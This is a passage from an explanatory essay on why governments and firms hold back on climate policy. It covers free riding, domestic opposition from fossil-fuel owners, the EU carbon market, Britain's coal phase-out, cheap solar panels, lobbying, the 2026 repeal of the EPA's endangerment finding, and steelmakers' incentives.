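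If free riding explains carbon prices and a tonne does $190 of damage, each percentage point of world population should add $1.90 to a country's price. The figures for the 195 countries imply a 95% range of roughly −$0.85 to +$0.40, so the estimated effect is not statistically significant, but the data are precise enough to exclude an effect of the predicted size. Allowing countries to form a treaty does not explain the mismatch. When countries differ only in population, at most two of them form a stable coalition, usually the two largest, and these should then charge even more than they would alone.

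The test has weaknesses. China and India together have more than a third of the world's people, so they weigh heavily in the full sample, but they are poorer than the United States or Japan. Their governments may have more urgent uses for the money, which would lower the carbon price that is in their national interest. A carbon price also measures only part of a country's effort. In 2020 China subsidised renewable power heavily, but its national carbon market did not open until 2021. The United States relied on vehicle standards and tax credits, and its carbon price of 73 cents came from state schemes such as California's.

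The most serious problem is that many of the countries with a carbon price belong to the EU, which sets a single price for all its members through its carbon market. Malta faces the same permit price as Germany, so comparing the two does not show how a country's size affects its government's incentives. Treating the EU as one country would leave far fewer independent cases.

These findings also seem to conflict with Chen and Zeckhauser's, described earlier, that larger countries made bigger pledges for the Paris conference relative to their income. They can both be true, since a pledge is a statement to other governments, while a carbon price has to overcome opposition from those at home who would lose from it. If so, the pattern that free riding predicts appears in governments' pledges but not in the policies they carry out. That would be good evidence that something at home stops large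 countries from doing even what is in their own interest, but no one has tested pledges and carbon prices together.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Schmidt and colleagues cite a survey in which experts from the UN climate convention and the IPCC ranked opposition from special interest groups as the most important obstacle to climate policy. Fewer of these experts gave a high rating to free riding than to most other obstacles. Schmidt and colleagues also cite an analysis of more than 200 national and regional jurisdictions, in which good governance and public belief in climate change were the best predictors of a high carbon price, and heavy fossil fuel use was the main barrier.

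The right remedy depends on why governments hold back. If they want other countries to pay for cutting emissions, tariffs on countries that don't join a climate agreement address the cause. If the reason is that steelworkers fear for their jobs, a border charge on carbon-intensive imports may be enough, and tariffs on other goods would needlessly start a trade war.

### Learning from other countries' policies

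The political scientist Justin Melnick finds that governments do more about climate change when others do more. By contrast, Aklin and Mildenberger treat other countries' policies as largely irrelevant, and in the adjusted ten-country example above, governments do slightly less when others do more. *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking* (Melnick, 2025) uses a database of the climate laws that 199 countries and the EU passed between 1990 and 2024. In an average year, about a third of governments passed at least one. When the number of laws passed elsewhere doubled, the chance that a given country would pass one the next year was about 19 percentage points higher, even after allowing for each country's own long-term trend. Two indices of policy strictness, covering 40 and 50 jurisdictions, showed the same pattern. A one-point rise in the average elsewhere went with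 a rise of more than 0.8 points at home a year later.

Governments may all be reacting to the same thing, such as a heatwave, a UN summit or a fall in the price of solar panels, rather than to one another. To address this, Melnick looked at the American elections of 2016 and 2020, which abruptly changed what other governments could expect from the United States. If other governments made up for American inaction, they should have passed more climate laws after Donald Trump won and fewer after Joe Biden did. There was no clear change after the 2016 election, and after Biden's victory the monthly chance that a country would pass a climate law rose by 7 percentage points, from a base of about 12%.

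The 2020 result is less persuasive than it first appears. Melnick's estimate uses about four years of data on either side of the election, though it gives more weight to the months near the vote. China, Japan and South Korea announced net-zero targets in the six weeks before the election. Governments were also writing pandemic recovery plans, many of which included money for clean energy. The database also counts laws on research and on adapting to climate change, which do not cut emissions. Melnick presents his results as correlations and as a check on whether the usual assumption is plausible. They do show that governments have not, on the whole, relaxed their own efforts when others acted.

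His explanation is that early movers reveal information. Nobody knows in advance whether switching to clean energy will pay off economically, and each government has only its own uncertain estimate. In his model, one country moves first and another watches. Suppose both initially expect a return of 0.5, and the second country's own research also suggests 0.5. If it then sees the first country invest heavily, it can infer that the first country's research was encouraging, say a return of 2. Giving the three figures equal weight, it doubles its estimate to (0.5 + 0.5 + 2) ÷ 3 = 1.

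The second country is still tempted to free ride, because the first country's cuts make its own slightly less valuable. Whether it acts or waits depends on how optimistic it has become compared with the risk of spending money on an unproven policy. The same early mover can therefore encourage one country and give another an excuse to wait. Melnick also found stricter policies in countries where more of the public called climate change an important issue, which fits his account but would fit distributive conflict equally well.

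### What the European carbon market achieved

The power stations and heavy industry covered by the EU carbon market emitted about half as much in 2024 as in 2005. Most of that fall would have happened without the market, because governments were also subsidising wind and solar power, and the 2008 financial crisis closed factories.

Researchers have therefore tried to estimate what emissions would have been without the market. Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin, who co-wrote the critique of free riding, estimated in 2020 that the market had prevented about 1.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8% of the EU's total emissions. Antoine Dechezleprêtre, Daniel Nachtigall and Frank Venmans compared plants in the market with similar ones outside it and found that it had cut emissions by about 10% between 2005 and 2012, with no sign of harm to the firms' revenue or employment.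 Jonathan Colmer and colleagues studied French manufacturers and estimated a reduction of 14 to 16%, also with no visible loss of output.

These cuts were real and cost little, and Europe made them while the United States had no comparable policy. But they were small compared with what Europe's own goals required. For years governments issued too many permits, and in 2013 the price fell below €3 a tonne. It recovered only after reforms, most importantly in 2018, took surplus permits off the market.

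The politics of the EU's carbon permit market explain both its survival and its early weakness. The European Commission proposed a tax on carbon and energy in 1992, but EU tax laws need every government's consent, and the plan failed. A permit market needed only a qualified majority. Governments gave away nearly all the early permits, which weakened heavy industry's opposition. Power companies even profited, because they raised electricity prices as though they had paid for their free permits. Poorer members in eastern Europe later accepted tighter limits in return for a share of the revenue. The coalition behind the market therefore included many of the firms it regulated. Household bills never showed the carbon price, and when the EU planned to extend pricing to petrol and home heating, governments agreed to postpone the start from 2027 to 2028.

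### How Britain stopped burning coal for power

Coal produced about 40% of Britain's electricity in 2012. The last coal power station, Ratcliffe-on-Soar near Nottingham, closed on 30 September 2024.

The most effective single measure was a tax on carbon from power stations, which the government introduced in April 2013 on top of the low European permit price and had raised to £18 a tonne by 2015. Generating a megawatt-hour of electricity from coal releases roughly 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against 0.4 from gas, so the tax added about £16 to the cost of coal power and £7 to that of gas, a difference of £9 when wholesale electricity sold for around £40. Britain already had gas plants that were partly idle, so companies could switch quickly. Coal's share of electricity generation fell from 22% in 2015 to 9% in 2016.

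The economist Marion Leroutier compared Britain with a combination of other European countries that had followed a similar path before the tax. She found that power-sector emissions were 20 to 26% lower on average between 2013 and 2017 than they would otherwise have been, and attributed at least four-fifths of the difference to the tax. European limits on air pollution had also forced some old coal stations to close, and subsidised wind farms replaced some of the lost coal power.

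Britain had little to gain from this in climate terms. It causes about 1% of global emissions, and under the European market's rules at the time, a plant in Poland or Germany could emit more by using permits that British power stations no longer needed. A purely self-interested government would not have done it for the sake of the climate.

Domestic conflict explains the episode better, chiefly because coal interests had already lost most of their political power. Britain had well over 150,000 coal miners when their union went on strike in 1984, and only a few thousand by 2013. The last deep mine closed in December 2015. No party still depended on the votes of working miners, and most owners of coal power stations also owned gas plants or wind farms. The Treasury liked the tax because it raised roughly £1 billion a year. Only a handful of members of Parliament had voted against the 2008 Climate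 Change Act, which sets legally binding limits on national emissions.

Manufacturers complained about electricity costs, and the government responded by freezing the tax and compensating the largest users. The broad agreement between parties has since broken down. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act. She did not promise to bring back coal power, which would be expensive because the plants have been demolished or are being dismantled.

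### How solar panels became cheap

Germany and China, the two countries that did most to make solar power cheap, acted largely for domestic reasons, and the rest of the world received most of the benefit.

In 2000 Germany's governing Social Democrats and Greens passed a law that guaranteed owners of solar panels about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years. That was more than ten times the wholesale price of electricity. Homeowners and farmers put panels on their roofs, including in conservative Bavaria, and by the end of 2010 Germany had over two-fifths of the world's solar capacity. Electricity customers paid for this through a surcharge on their bills, but the government exempted much of heavy industry.

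Manufacturers learn as they produce more. Over several decades, the price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total capacity ever produced has doubled. Worldwide capacity grew from a little over 1 gigawatt in 2000 to about 40 in 2010, or roughly five doublings. At 20% each, five doublings would cut the price to about a third of its starting level (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The cost of panels fell by 97% between 1980 and 2012, and Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik attributed about 60% of that fall to research, larger factories and experience that policies to expand the market had encouraged.

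Chinese companies built most of the factories that supplied this demand. City and provincial governments wanted jobs and exports, so they competed to attract these companies with cheap land, loans and tax breaks. The International Energy Agency found in 2022 that China had invested over $50 billion in new solar manufacturing since 2011, ten times as much as Europe, and held more than 80% of every stage of production. Some of its cost advantage came from cheap coal power, and the US government says some came from forced labour in Xinjiang. Electricity from a new large solar plant cost about 90% less in 2023 than in 2010.

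A free-riding country would have waited for others to pay for the expensive early solar panels. German consumers paid because the law gave a large group of people a guaranteed income from their rooftop panels, while the surcharge on each household was small at first. That coalition weakened as the surcharge rose and Chinese competition bankrupted German manufacturers. The government cut the guaranteed prices for solar power, and annual installations fell from more than 7 gigawatts in 2012 to under 2 in 2014.

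Prices kept falling because China had by then become the largest market for solar panels as well as the largest producer. In 2024 it installed about 277 gigawatts, nearly three times as much as Germany had ever built. Falling prices influence other countries more strongly than the learning in Melnick's model. A government watching Germany in 2005 learned that a solar programme was possible, but by 2020 it could also buy the panels for a small fraction of what Germans had paid. Cheap panels also change the free-riding problem, because a country that builds solar farms to save money has no reason to wait for others. But they do less for steel or aviation, and a country can build solar farms and still burn coal.

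## How owners of fossil-fuel assets block policy

Coal, oil and gas companies employ far fewer people than would gain from a stable climate, yet they have won many of the domestic fights over climate policy. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why the many people who would gain from a policy rarely organise to support it, even when they know what they would gain.

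### Ten firms against 100 million people

Suppose a climate law would give 100 million people benefits worth $20 each and cost ten firms $100 million each. The benefits total $2 billion and the costs $1 billion, so the country should pass it. Suppose also that every $1 million either side spends on lobbying moves the law's chance of passing by one percentage point.

A firm that spends $1 million alone reduces its expected loss by $1 million, so it breaks even. If all ten firms each pay $1 million into a trade association, the odds of the policy passing fall by ten points and each firm's expected loss falls by $10 million. With only ten members, the association can easily see who has paid.

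The public could undo this for ten cents per person, and each person would get $2 in expected benefits. But one person's ten cents changes the odds of the law passing by one in a billion, which is worth two millionths of a cent to that person. So even people who understand this have no reason to contribute. They free ride on each other, as countries do, although they all want the same law.

Concentrated interests have an advantage, but large groups sometimes win. The political scientist James Q. Wilson used the term "entrepreneurial politics" for cases where an activist or politician organises a scattered public against a concentrated industry, with clean air laws as his example. The US Senate passed its version of the Clean Air Act of 1970 by 73 votes to 0.

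### When an asset would lose all its value

Fossil-fuel companies also have more to lose than most firms that face new regulation. A mine might sell coal for $60 a tonne and spend $50 digging it up. Burning a tonne of coal releases roughly 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a carbon price of $5 per tonne of carbon dioxide adds about $12 to the cost of using it. If power stations can switch to gas and refuse to pay more, the mine has to absorb that $12, loses about $2 on every tonne and closes. A supermarket facing the same carbon price pays slightly more for electricity.

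*Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2021) calls a conflict existential when something of central importance to one side could disappear completely. It divides owners into those whose assets cause warming, such as oil fields and cattle farms, and those whose assets warming threatens, such as coastal houses and fisheries. Climate policy lowers the value of the first group's assets, and a lack of policy lowers the value of the second group's. The paper cites an estimate that meeting the 2°C goal could reduce the value of fossil-fuel investments by $4 trillion.

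An individual owner can sell, but the buyer then has the same reason to oppose climate policy. Some owners cannot sell without a large loss. Colgan and colleagues give the examples of Saudi Arabia, which could hardly leave the oil business, and a coal miner whose skills are worth less in the solar industry.

They also assume that wealth brings political power. Fossil-fuel owners who blocked policy would then keep their assets valuable and could pay to block more of it, while a policy that lasted long enough would weaken its opponents by making those assets worth less. They expect owners of assets threatened by warming to organise too as the damage grows.

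The political scientist Matthew Paterson doubts this last step. The Netherlands has much to lose from rising seas but has been lukewarm about acting on climate change, and emissions per person in the Maldives roughly quadrupled between 1990 and 2016. He also points out that emissions take a decade or more to have their full effect and replacing equipment takes years more, so by the time owners of beach houses are desperate, cutting emissions can no longer save the houses. He thinks the real rivals of fossil-fuel owners are the owners of solar farms, railways and other low-carbon assets, whose profits grow as policy advances.

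The evidence so far favours Paterson. Homeowners threatened by climate change have not brought down a coal industry anywhere, while solar and wind companies have at least become regular participants in energy politics, though they are still weaker than fossil-fuel owners. Jessica Green, one of the three authors Paterson criticises, has since written a book on existential politics. *Existential Politics*, the University of Toronto's summary of the book, describes owners of green assets as fewer than fossil-fuel owners and relatively weak.

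### Employers on the right, unions on the left

In *Carbon Captured* (2020), the political scientist Matto Mildenberger explains that carbon-intensive industries have what he calls double representation: their owners have influence in parties of the right, and their workers have influence in parties of the left through trade unions. Electing a party that does not depend on business therefore often fails to overcome opposition to climate policy, because these industries have defenders in that party too.

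In April 2011, while Julia Gillard's Labor government was designing Australia's carbon price, the leader of the Australian Workers' Union said his union would withdraw its support if the policy eliminated a single steel job. The government later promised steelmakers A$300 million and gave the most exposed industries free permits for 94.5% of their sector's average emissions. In the United States, the mineworkers' union and the coal companies both campaigned against the Kyoto Protocol.

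Mildenberger compares Norway, the United States and Australia. In Norway, unions and employers' associations have a regular place in policymaking, so the industries that would lose from a carbon tax helped to design it. Norway's early carbon tax largely spared metal smelters and put much of the cost on motorists. In the other two countries, polluters' access depended more on who was in power, and policy came later and was less stable. Australia's carbon price, for example, lasted two years. However, three countries are a small sample, and double representation alone would not predict Norway's heavy tax on offshore oil and gas producers.

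### What Exxon's scientists projected

In the 1980s and early 1990s, owners of fossil-fuel assets rarely had to fight hard against climate policy. Colgan and colleagues argue that casting doubt on the science was enough to keep people threatened by warming from organising.

The best-documented case is Exxon, which merged with Mobil in 1999. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares all the global temperature projections found in the company's internal documents and its scientists' journal articles from 1977 to 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63 and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on whether the comparison allowed for differences between expected and actual greenhouse gas levels. On average, they predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as university and government models of the time.

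Exxon's public statements were very different. In October 1997, two months before the Kyoto conference, its chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an audience in Beijing that the Earth was cooler than it had been 20 years earlier. He added that waiting 20 years to act was very unlikely to affect temperatures much by the middle of the 21st century.

ExxonMobil replied that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions. It also pointed to a 2019 New York court ruling that the state had failed to prove the company misled investors. That case concerned how ExxonMobil accounted for future climate regulation, so the ruling does not settle whether the company misled the public about the science. In 2020 a company executive also criticised earlier work by Supran and Oreskes for mixing up Exxon and Mobil. The criticism is fair for advertisements from before the merger, many of which were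 Mobil's, but it does not affect the temperature projections or Raymond's speech.

Some of the projections in the study came from outside models that Exxon's scientists had only reported, and others had been published in scientific journals, so Exxon was not hiding a discovery. Governments also had the Charney report from 1979 and, from 1990, the IPCC's assessments. The study shows that Exxon publicly disputed conclusions its own scientists shared, but it cannot show how much sooner governments would have acted if the company had kept quiet.

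Companies also paid others to spread doubt, though the total is hard to establish. The sociologist Robert Brulle found that 91 American organisations that opposed climate action had a combined income averaging just over $900 million a year between 2003 and 2010. Most of these groups, such as the Heritage Foundation, also work on other issues such as taxes and health care, and Brulle could not separate the share that went to climate. Newspapers widely misreported the whole sum as spending on climate denial. Much of the money he could trace came from conservative foundations, and some of their donors have no stake in oil or coal.

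### What lobbying buys

American law requires lobbyists to report what they earn or spend and which issues they work on. In *The climate lobby* (2018), Brulle used these reports to estimate that organisations spent more than $2 billion lobbying Congress on climate change between 2000 and 2016, about 4% of all lobbying. Electric utilities spent the most, about $550 million, followed by fossil-fuel companies with $370 million and transport companies with $250 million. Together these three sectors outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about ten to one.

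The ratio somewhat exaggerates the imbalance. The Climate Book's *Why Didn't They Act?* notes that Brulle did not separate spending for climate action from spending against it, though it assumes that most or all of the fossil-fuel lobbying was against. This is less safe to assume for utilities, because companies with nuclear plants or gas can gain from a carbon price, and some lobbied for one. The reports also do not divide a lobbyist's fee between issues, so any climate total is partly guesswork. On the other hand, the ratio leaves out advertising and campaign donations.

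Colgan and colleagues cite another estimate, which puts climate lobbying by BP, Shell, ExxonMobil, Chevron and Total at more than $200 million a year. Shell rejected the premise of the report behind this figure and said that it supported the Paris Agreement.

Spending on lobbying does not prove influence. In *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode (2019) tried to measure how lobbying affected the climate bill that the House of Representatives passed in 2009 and the Senate never voted on. Companies and other groups spent more than $700 million lobbying on the bill. To find out who expected to gain or lose, Meng and Rode compared share prices with an online betting market on whether the United States would adopt an emissions permit scheme. If a coal company's shares fell by 1% when the odds rose by ten points, investors expected the law to reduce the company's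 value by about 10%.

Meng and Rode then used a model of how firms set their lobbying budgets to estimate how much lobbying changed the bill's chances. Firms on both sides lobbied, but spending by those expecting losses was more effective. Overall, lobbying lowered the bill's chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%. Meng and Rode value that 13-point drop at $60 billion in expected climate damage, so the lobbying cost far less than the harm it may have caused.

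The estimate assumes that bettors and investors judged the bill correctly and that firms spent their lobbying money sensibly. It covers only publicly traded companies, so it leaves out Koch Industries, a private oil and chemicals group that opposed the bill. Even if the estimate is right, the bill had a 45% chance of failing without any lobbying. The country was in a deep recession, and the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate.

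Campaign donations probably change fewer votes than people suppose. In *Oil and gas companies invest in legislators that vote against the environment* (2020), Matthew Goldberg and colleagues studied 28 years of contributions to members of Congress and found that those who voted against environmental laws received more oil and gas money afterwards. This suggests that companies mainly help politicians who already agree with them stay in office.

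### Weakening laws after they pass

Owners who lose a vote on a law can try to weaken it later, when fewer people are watching. In *Short Circuiting Policy* (2020), the political scientist Leah Stokes describes how American electric utilities weakened state clean energy laws they had failed to stop. She argues that opponents often underestimate a law when it passes, because nobody yet knows how it will work. Once it starts to cost them money, they lobby regulators, fund challengers to its supporters in party primaries and go to court.

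In 2008 Ohio's legislature voted almost unanimously to make utilities get 12.5% of their electricity from renewable sources by 2025. It froze the requirement in 2014, and in 2019 it cut the target to 8.5%, ended the state's energy-saving programme and made customers subsidise two nuclear plants and two old coal plants. Federal prosecutors later showed that FirstEnergy, whose subsidiary owned the nuclear plants, had paid about $60 million to a group controlled by Larry Householder, the speaker of the state's House of Representatives. FirstEnergy admitted its part and agreed to pay a $230 million penalty, and in 2023 a judge sentenced Householder to 20 years in prison.

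Bribery on this scale is rare, but the sequence is common enough to matter for any count of climate laws. Melnick used the number of laws that governments pass, which is a poor guide to how many still bind anyone ten years later.

### Governments that own the oil

State-owned companies produce more than half of the world's oil. The governments that own these companies also make policy, so they don't need to lobby. Oil provided about 60% of the Saudi government's revenue in 2024, and oil and gas provided about 30% of Russia's federal revenue.

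In the ten-country example, a free rider still hopes the other nine countries will cut 10 units each. A country that sells oil to those nine may lose more from their cuts than it gains from a cooler climate, and so prefer that they cut nothing. A free rider has no reason to stop other countries from acting, or from learning why they should, but such an oil exporter does. Saudi Arabia worked hard to undermine the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, an effort that Colgan and colleagues call obstruction. At that year's climate conference, Saudi Arabia, Russia, Kuwait and the United States refused to let the final text welcome the report, and because the text required consensus, their refusal was enough to keep that wording out.

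Russia has supported a climate treaty when it stood to gain. Its ratification in 2004 brought the Kyoto Protocol into force. The collapse of Soviet industry had left Russia with emissions permits to sell, and the EU had just agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. Norway fits a theory based on assets less well. It is a large oil exporter that favours climate policy, perhaps because, as Colgan and colleagues note, it has moved much of its oil wealth into a fund that invests in other assets.

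Whole towns can depend on an asset too. Colgan and colleagues describe Bełchatów in Poland, where a coal mine and power plants generate a fifth of the country's electricity. The company that runs them employs 8,000 people in a city of 60,000, and most other residents depend on those wages indirectly. The city honours the miners' patron saint and has an "on" button as its logo. A payment for lost wages would replace only part of what the city would lose. But attachment to coal can fade once the jobs have gone. Paterson observes that when companies propose new mines in Britain, people from mining families are often among the opponents, because they remember what the work did to miners' health.

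Voters in economically vulnerable regions can punish a government even when fossil-fuel companies stay quiet. Genovese, in *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, notes growing unease among these voters about international climate cooperation. She adds that fossil-fuel producers can either block a policy or pass its cost on to consumers, who may then turn against the policy.

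### Who asked for the end of the endangerment finding

On 12 February 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repealed its 2009 "endangerment finding", which had concluded that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, along with all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. The repeal was the largest recent victory for opponents of climate policy, and it went further than the main American oil lobby had wanted. The EPA had made the finding after the Supreme Court ruled in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) that the Clean Air Act covers greenhouse gases. The finding obliged the agency to regulate emissions from new vehicles and also supported climate rules for other industries.

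The agency gave two main reasons for the repeal, according to the National Law Review's *In a Significant Step Towards Deregulation, EPA Repeals 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026). It argued that the Act does not authorise vehicle standards aimed at global climate change, and that even eliminating all emissions from American vehicles would make no material difference to the global climate by 2100. American road vehicles emit about 1.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If that continued until 2100, the extra warming would be about 0.05°C, by the rule of thumb in the first section. That is small, but almost any single industry in a single country also contributes little, so the same reasoning would excuse nearly all of them from cutting emissions.

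The campaign against the endangerment finding began before the second Trump administration, and some early petitioners were not energy companies. *Liberty v EPA Complaint* (2021), published by the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, shows that a Californian tomato processor with gas-fired boilers petitioned the EPA in 2017 to reconsider the finding. Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's plan for a new administration, called for a system to update it, according to DeSmog's *Who Are the Climate Deniers Fighting the Endangerment Finding?* (2025). President Trump ordered a review on his first day back in office.

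Myron Ebell, a veteran opponent of climate regulation, gave the credit to four people, none of whom runs an oil company: Russell Vought, who heads the White House budget office; Jeffrey Clark, who oversees federal regulation there; Mandy Gunasekara, who wrote the EPA chapter of Project 2025; and Jonathan Brightbill, a lawyer at the Department of Energy. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Scrapping the Engagement Finding* takes his remark from the New York Times.

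The oil industry wanted to end the vehicle standards, which would have cut petrol sales. Its main trade association, the American Petroleum Institute (API), had challenged them in court (API, *API Statement on EPA Proposal to Repeal Vehicle Emissions Standards*, 2025). It also backed repealing the finding for vehicles. But a month before the repeal, its president, Mike Sommers, said it would not support repealing the finding for power plants and other stationary facilities (Volcovici, *US oil lobby group backs repeal of key climate rule for vehicles*, 2026). He said the EPA clearly had authority over those facilities, and that API's members supported federal rules on methane.

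Fear of lawsuits is another motive, according to *An Endangerment Whodunnit* by Fieldnotes, a group that investigates the oil industry. It says the institute led opposition to the finding for years and then held back because of this fear. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not sue power companies over their emissions under federal common law, because Congress had given the job of regulating emissions to the EPA. If the EPA has no such job, oil companies lose a defence against cities seeking compensation for climate damage. *Industry groups praise endangerment rollback, but they fret about lawsuits* (Chemnick, Cama and Lee, 2025) reports that many companies hinted at the same worry in their official comments on the proposal. Smaller producers have less to fear, since these lawsuits mostly name the largest companies, and the Petroleum Alliance of Oklahoma welcomed the repeal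 without any such reservation in a statement reported in OK Energy Today's *Petroleum Alliance* (2026).

The association that represents General Motors, Toyota, Volkswagen and nearly all other large manufacturers asked the EPA to roll back its vehicle emissions standards, but Tesla urged the agency to keep both the standards and the climate finding (Shepardson, 2025, *Tesla urges Trump administration to keep vehicle emissions rules, climate finding*). Tesla, which sells only electric cars, earned about $2.8 billion in 2024 by selling credits to rivals that needed them to comply with emissions rules around the world.

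Fieldnotes still holds the industry responsible, because several of the officials involved had represented oil, gas or petrochemical interests while out of government. Democrats on a Senate committee asked Exxon, Chevron, General Motors, the Heritage Foundation and others for documents about their role. The Heritage Foundation (2025) replied that its position was the scientific and moral one, and that officials count the harms of fossil fuels but ignore the benefits. Those benefits are real and belong in any decision about how strict a standard should be, but they do not affect whether the pollution endangers people, which is the question in the Clean Air Act.

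The evidence suggests that fossil-fuel companies helped build a movement they no longer fully control. Olson's logic explains why they funded lawyers and think tanks, but not why those people carried on when the biggest companies had become nervous. Explaining that requires looking at conviction and party loyalty.

Health and environmental groups sued over the EPA's repeal of the 2009 endangerment finding on 18 February, and 24 states and several cities and counties followed a month later (Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*). The repeal took effect on 20 April. In late July, most of the challengers asked the court to pause the case so that the EPA would have to redo its analysis of whether vehicle rules are futile. On 5 October, a federal appeals court refused to suspend the repeal during a separate challenge by a group of young plaintiffs (Lotshaw, 2026,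 *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*). The court did not decide in that ruling whether the repeal is lawful, and analysts expect the dispute to reach the Supreme Court.

Even some critics of the endangerment finding expect the EPA to have trouble defending its repeal in court. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* (2026) is by a legal scholar who once wrote a brief arguing that the Clean Air Act was never meant to cover climate change. He calls the repeal costly and symbolic because the Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2007 and rarely reverses its own readings of a statute. But if the Court did reverse itself, a future president could not restore the standards without a new law from Congress.

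### Policies that passed anyway

Governments have overcome opposition from fossil-fuel owners often enough to show that it helps if the industry is already small or has a substitute to sell. Britain's coal industry had lost most of its workers before the carbon tax ended what was left of it. When the Montreal Protocol phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, the largest producer could sell the substitutes. Where neither condition holds, governments have usually had to pay compensation.

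The most expensive example is Germany, which passed a law in 2020 to end coal power by 2038 at the latest. A commission that included unions, power companies, environmental groups and mining regions had negotiated the terms. The government promised up to €40 billion to the mining regions and €4.35 billion to the two main operators of lignite mines and plants. Critics argued that many of the plants would have closed anyway as the European carbon price rose, in which case the payments added little climate protection. But the payments did win the consent of groups that could have kept fighting the phase-out.

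Spain spent far less. In 2018 its Socialist government agreed with unions and mining companies to close most of the remaining coal mines in return for early retirement, retraining and €250 million of investment. *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy* (Diane Bolet, Fergus Green and Mikel González-Eguino, 2024) found that the Socialists' vote share rose by roughly two percentage points more in coal-mining towns than in similar places. But Spanish mining was tiny by then, and EU rules were about to end the subsidies it depended on, so the miners had little bargaining power.

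California kept its climate law without paying off its opponents. In 2010 two Texas oil refiners, Valero and Tesoro, funded much of a referendum campaign to suspend the law until unemployment fell. Environmental groups, technology investors and clean energy companies raised about three times as much as the refiners' side, and more than 61% of voters rejected the proposal. The rival owners Paterson describes were on the winning side. But California was an unusually favourable place for them, because it produces no coal and has many wealthy investors who care about the climate.

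The United States then tried to create such rivals nationwide. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered tax credits for clean power, batteries and electric cars instead of pricing carbon, and companies put most of the new factories in districts with Republican representatives. In August 2024, eighteen House Republicans asked their leaders not to repeal all the credits. But in July 2025, almost every House Republican voted for a budget law that ended the credit for electric cars within three months and phased out those for wind and solar power. The new industries were young, and their supporters in Congress feared President Trump more than they feared local employers.

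The law kept the credits for nuclear power and for capturing carbon dioxide, and it increased the credit for carbon dioxide that oil companies pump underground to force out more oil.

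## Why companies that accept the science keep emitting

A company can accept climate science, stay out of fights over climate law and still not cut its emissions, because its rivals would undersell it if it did. Steel is a clear example because one firm's steel is much like another's and most buyers choose by price.

### A steelmaker and its rivals

Suppose a steelmaker emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide and earns a $60 profit for each tonne of steel it sells. New equipment would eliminate one of those two tonnes of carbon dioxide at a cost of $80. If the firm installs the equipment alone and customers can still buy steel elsewhere at the old price, it loses $20 on every tonne it sells.

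If a law makes every steelmaker halve its emissions, they all face the extra $80, and the price of steel rises by about that much. Each firm earns roughly $60 again, though customers buy a little less steel. A firm that could not survive being the only one to cut emissions can therefore survive a law that makes every firm cut them, and can honestly support one.

A carbon price can have the same effect if it is high enough. At a price of p dollars per tonne emitted, a steelmaker that changes nothing pays 2p dollars per tonne of steel, while one that halves its emissions pays 80 + p dollars. Halving is cheaper once p exceeds $80. The table gives the firm's profit per tonne of steel, assuming that all steelmakers pay the same carbon price and that the price of steel rises by the cost of the cheaper option.

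| | Firm changes nothing | Firm halves its emissions |
|---|---|---|
| No carbon price, rivals change nothing | $60 | −$20 |
| Law makes every steelmaker halve emissions | – | $60 |
| Carbon price of $50 | $60 | $30 |
| Carbon price of $80 | $60 | $60 |
| Carbon price of $100 | $40 | $60 |

If this firm's government were the only one to charge $100, and foreign rivals kept the price of steel down, the firm would lose $120 a tonne even after halving its emissions. This is the carbon leakage problem described earlier. The carbon price also has to last, because steelworks run for decades. If a firm invests when the price is $100 and a new government then lowers it to $50, the firm earns half as much as the rivals that waited. Australia's repeal of its carbon price shows that governments can reverse these policies, so waiting can be a reasonable choice.

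Steelmakers could instead promise one another to halve their emissions. But once the price of steel had risen by $80, a firm that broke its promise would earn $140 a tonne, while those that kept it would earn $60, the same as before the agreement. In the ten-country example, every country was better off when all of them cooperated. Steelmakers would gain almost nothing as businesses, because nearly all the benefit of a cooler climate goes to people outside the industry. They therefore have even less reason to keep a voluntary agreement than countries have to keep a treaty.

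### Customers, lenders and managers' pay

Customers could solve the problem by paying more for cleaner steel. A typical car contains about 0.9 tonnes of steel, so the switch would add roughly $72 to its cost, which few buyers would notice. Some manufacturers do pay more, including the truckmaker Volvo, which in 2021 took the first delivery of steel that the Swedish company SSAB had made with hydrogen instead of coal. However, about half of the world's steel goes into buildings and infrastructure, where contractors win work by bidding low and clients rarely ask how the steel was made.

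Banks have little reason to insist on the new equipment either, since a loan for a dirty furnace pays the same interest, and a bank that refuses the loan may lose the client to another bank. The Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment's *Rethinking Banking Engagement High Level Findings* (2026) summarises a workshop at which some participants argued that banks cannot change whole industries unless governments provide incentives such as carbon pricing. The steelmaker's figures support this conclusion, although it is also a convenient one for banks.

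Managers' pay can have the same effect. When BP reset its strategy in February 2025, it chose four main targets for cash flow, debt, costs and returns, and planned to base part of its pay on them until 2027 (BP's *Growing shareholder value* (2025)). Shell, by contrast, has included climate measures in annual bonuses and in the share awards of about 16,500 employees (Shell's *Energy Transition Strategy 2024* (2024)). These measures give managers a reason to meet the company's climate targets, but the board that sets the pay also sets the targets and can lower them.

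### Does the law forbid the sacrifice?

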